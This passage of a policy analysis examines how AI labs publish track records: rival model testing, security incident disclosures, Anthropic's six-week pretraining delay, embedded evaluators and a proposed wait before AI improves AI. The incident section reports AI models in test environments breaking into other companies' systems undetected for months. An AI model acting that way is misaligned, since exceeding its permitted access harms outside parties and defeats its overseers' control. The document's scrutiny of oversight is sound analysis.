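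Each company let a competitor choose the tests and publish unfavorable results about its products. That is hard to reconcile with a general fear of being checked, and it shows that competition doesn't always prevent openness. But anyone could already test these models, so the companies gave up less than they would have by sharing unreleased ones. Both had also launched newer models by the time the results appeared, so they could respond to a bad result by pointing to those. The tests revealed faults in the models but didn't show which executive had misjudged them.

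### Security incidents during testing

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records. It found that a contractor had mistakenly given one of its test environments internet access some months earlier, and that its models had got into the systems of three other companies.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that Hugging Face's security team spotted suspicious activity, that OpenAI says it did too, and that nobody detected the Anthropic incidents when they happened. They argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, since no independent body would have found them or required disclosure. They make this argument in support of a bill to license outside verifiers, but it also applies to California's law, which defines reportable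 incidents narrowly.

OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than Anthropic's, because Hugging Face already knew that something had happened and staying silent would have been a large risk. Anthropic could more easily have hidden its incidents, and disclosing them meant admitting that it had missed them for months. But once it had found them, it could hardly avoid warning the three companies, any of which might have gone public. It also made its disclosure just after a rival had admitted to something worse, and Scharfstein and Stein's model of herding implies that a mistake damages a reputation less when others have made it too.

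Anthropic at least searched its old records. A developer that never did so would have had nothing to disclose, and to outsiders it would have looked the same as a developer with no incidents. Aviation encourages people to report mistakes by protecting those who do, but AI developers have no comparable scheme. A company that publishes its failures currently gives critics and lawyers material that they don't get from a rival that searches less.

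Outsiders have since learned more about the OpenAI case than they could from the company's first account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) relies on an investigation by METR and uses the episode to argue that every developer should act as if it had happened to them. He also committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who would check whether the company follows its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators by the end of November.

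### A six-week delay

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the frontier in general. He also described steps Anthropic had already taken, including moving pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks" (passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

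News accounts differed on what Anthropic had held back. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of advanced models. Despite its headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had pushed back training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also described a delay to pretraining, and listed pauses in model launches among the company's voluntary practices. Amodei's own statement about the six weeks refers to pretraining. The distinction matters because a company that only holds back a release can still use the finished model to build the next one.

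If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. Nolan adds that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Yet its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have been reacting to rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company hadn't confirmed. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for slowing down.

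Anthropic had not published a planned start date for pretraining, so outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay, which weakens it as a track record. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could answer the question by comparing the original schedule with what happened.

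Whether Anthropic is ready to end the delay is just as hard to check. Amodei wrote that the company now required a higher standard of alignment and security, and Nolan reports that it could extend the delay in January if it wasn't satisfied. But Anthropic will judge its own progress. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that decision would depend entirely on its leaders' judgment.

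Another new promise is more specific. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. Nolan reports that Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry. An evaluator with access to internal records could easily check whether Anthropic had waited 14 days, provided both agreed on which models counted as frontier models.

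Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei's view that following AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law. A company driven by fear of lawsuits would ask for the opposite. A month earlier, however, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill for how much state law it would have overridden. The bills that Anthropic lobbies for will be better evidence of its position than Amodei's essay.

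### Who sets the test and who marks it

Anthropic and OpenAI published these records, at least in part, but the records vary widely in how well they meet the other criteria for a legible track record.

| Record | Dated and specific? | Who chose the measure? | Who judges it? | Could it show a named leader to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 shortfalls | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
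| Risk Reports | Dated, partly specific | Anthropic | Anthropic, sometimes with outside reviewers | Yes, in principle, because named officers approve them |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Mostly | Anthropic | Anthropic | No, because goals have no named owner |
| 2025 tests of each other's models | Yes | The rival | The rival | No |
| Incident disclosures | Yes | Nobody, since events forced the issue | The company, and METR in OpenAI's case | Yes, if the leader had made a forecast |
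| Anthropic's six-week delay | Partly | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, if insiders showed that there was no real delay |

The companies have been more willing to publish their organisations' failures than their leaders' predictions. Blame avoidance could explain this, but so could habit, since few companies in any industry score their executives' forecasts. Most of the records come from Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety and gains more from candour than most of its rivals would. Its behaviour shows that a frontier developer can publish a good deal about its failures and still attract investors, but it is weak evidence about xAI or Meta.

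In most rows, the company chose the measure, assessed its own performance, or did both. Embedded evaluators could change that, depending on what they may publish. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It could propose letting evaluators report a broken promise, and say who approved the decision, without the company's consent. Leaders afraid of blame should want that kind of record least. If companies must instead approve what evaluators publish, they could still choose what to leave out, which Amodei has complained about.
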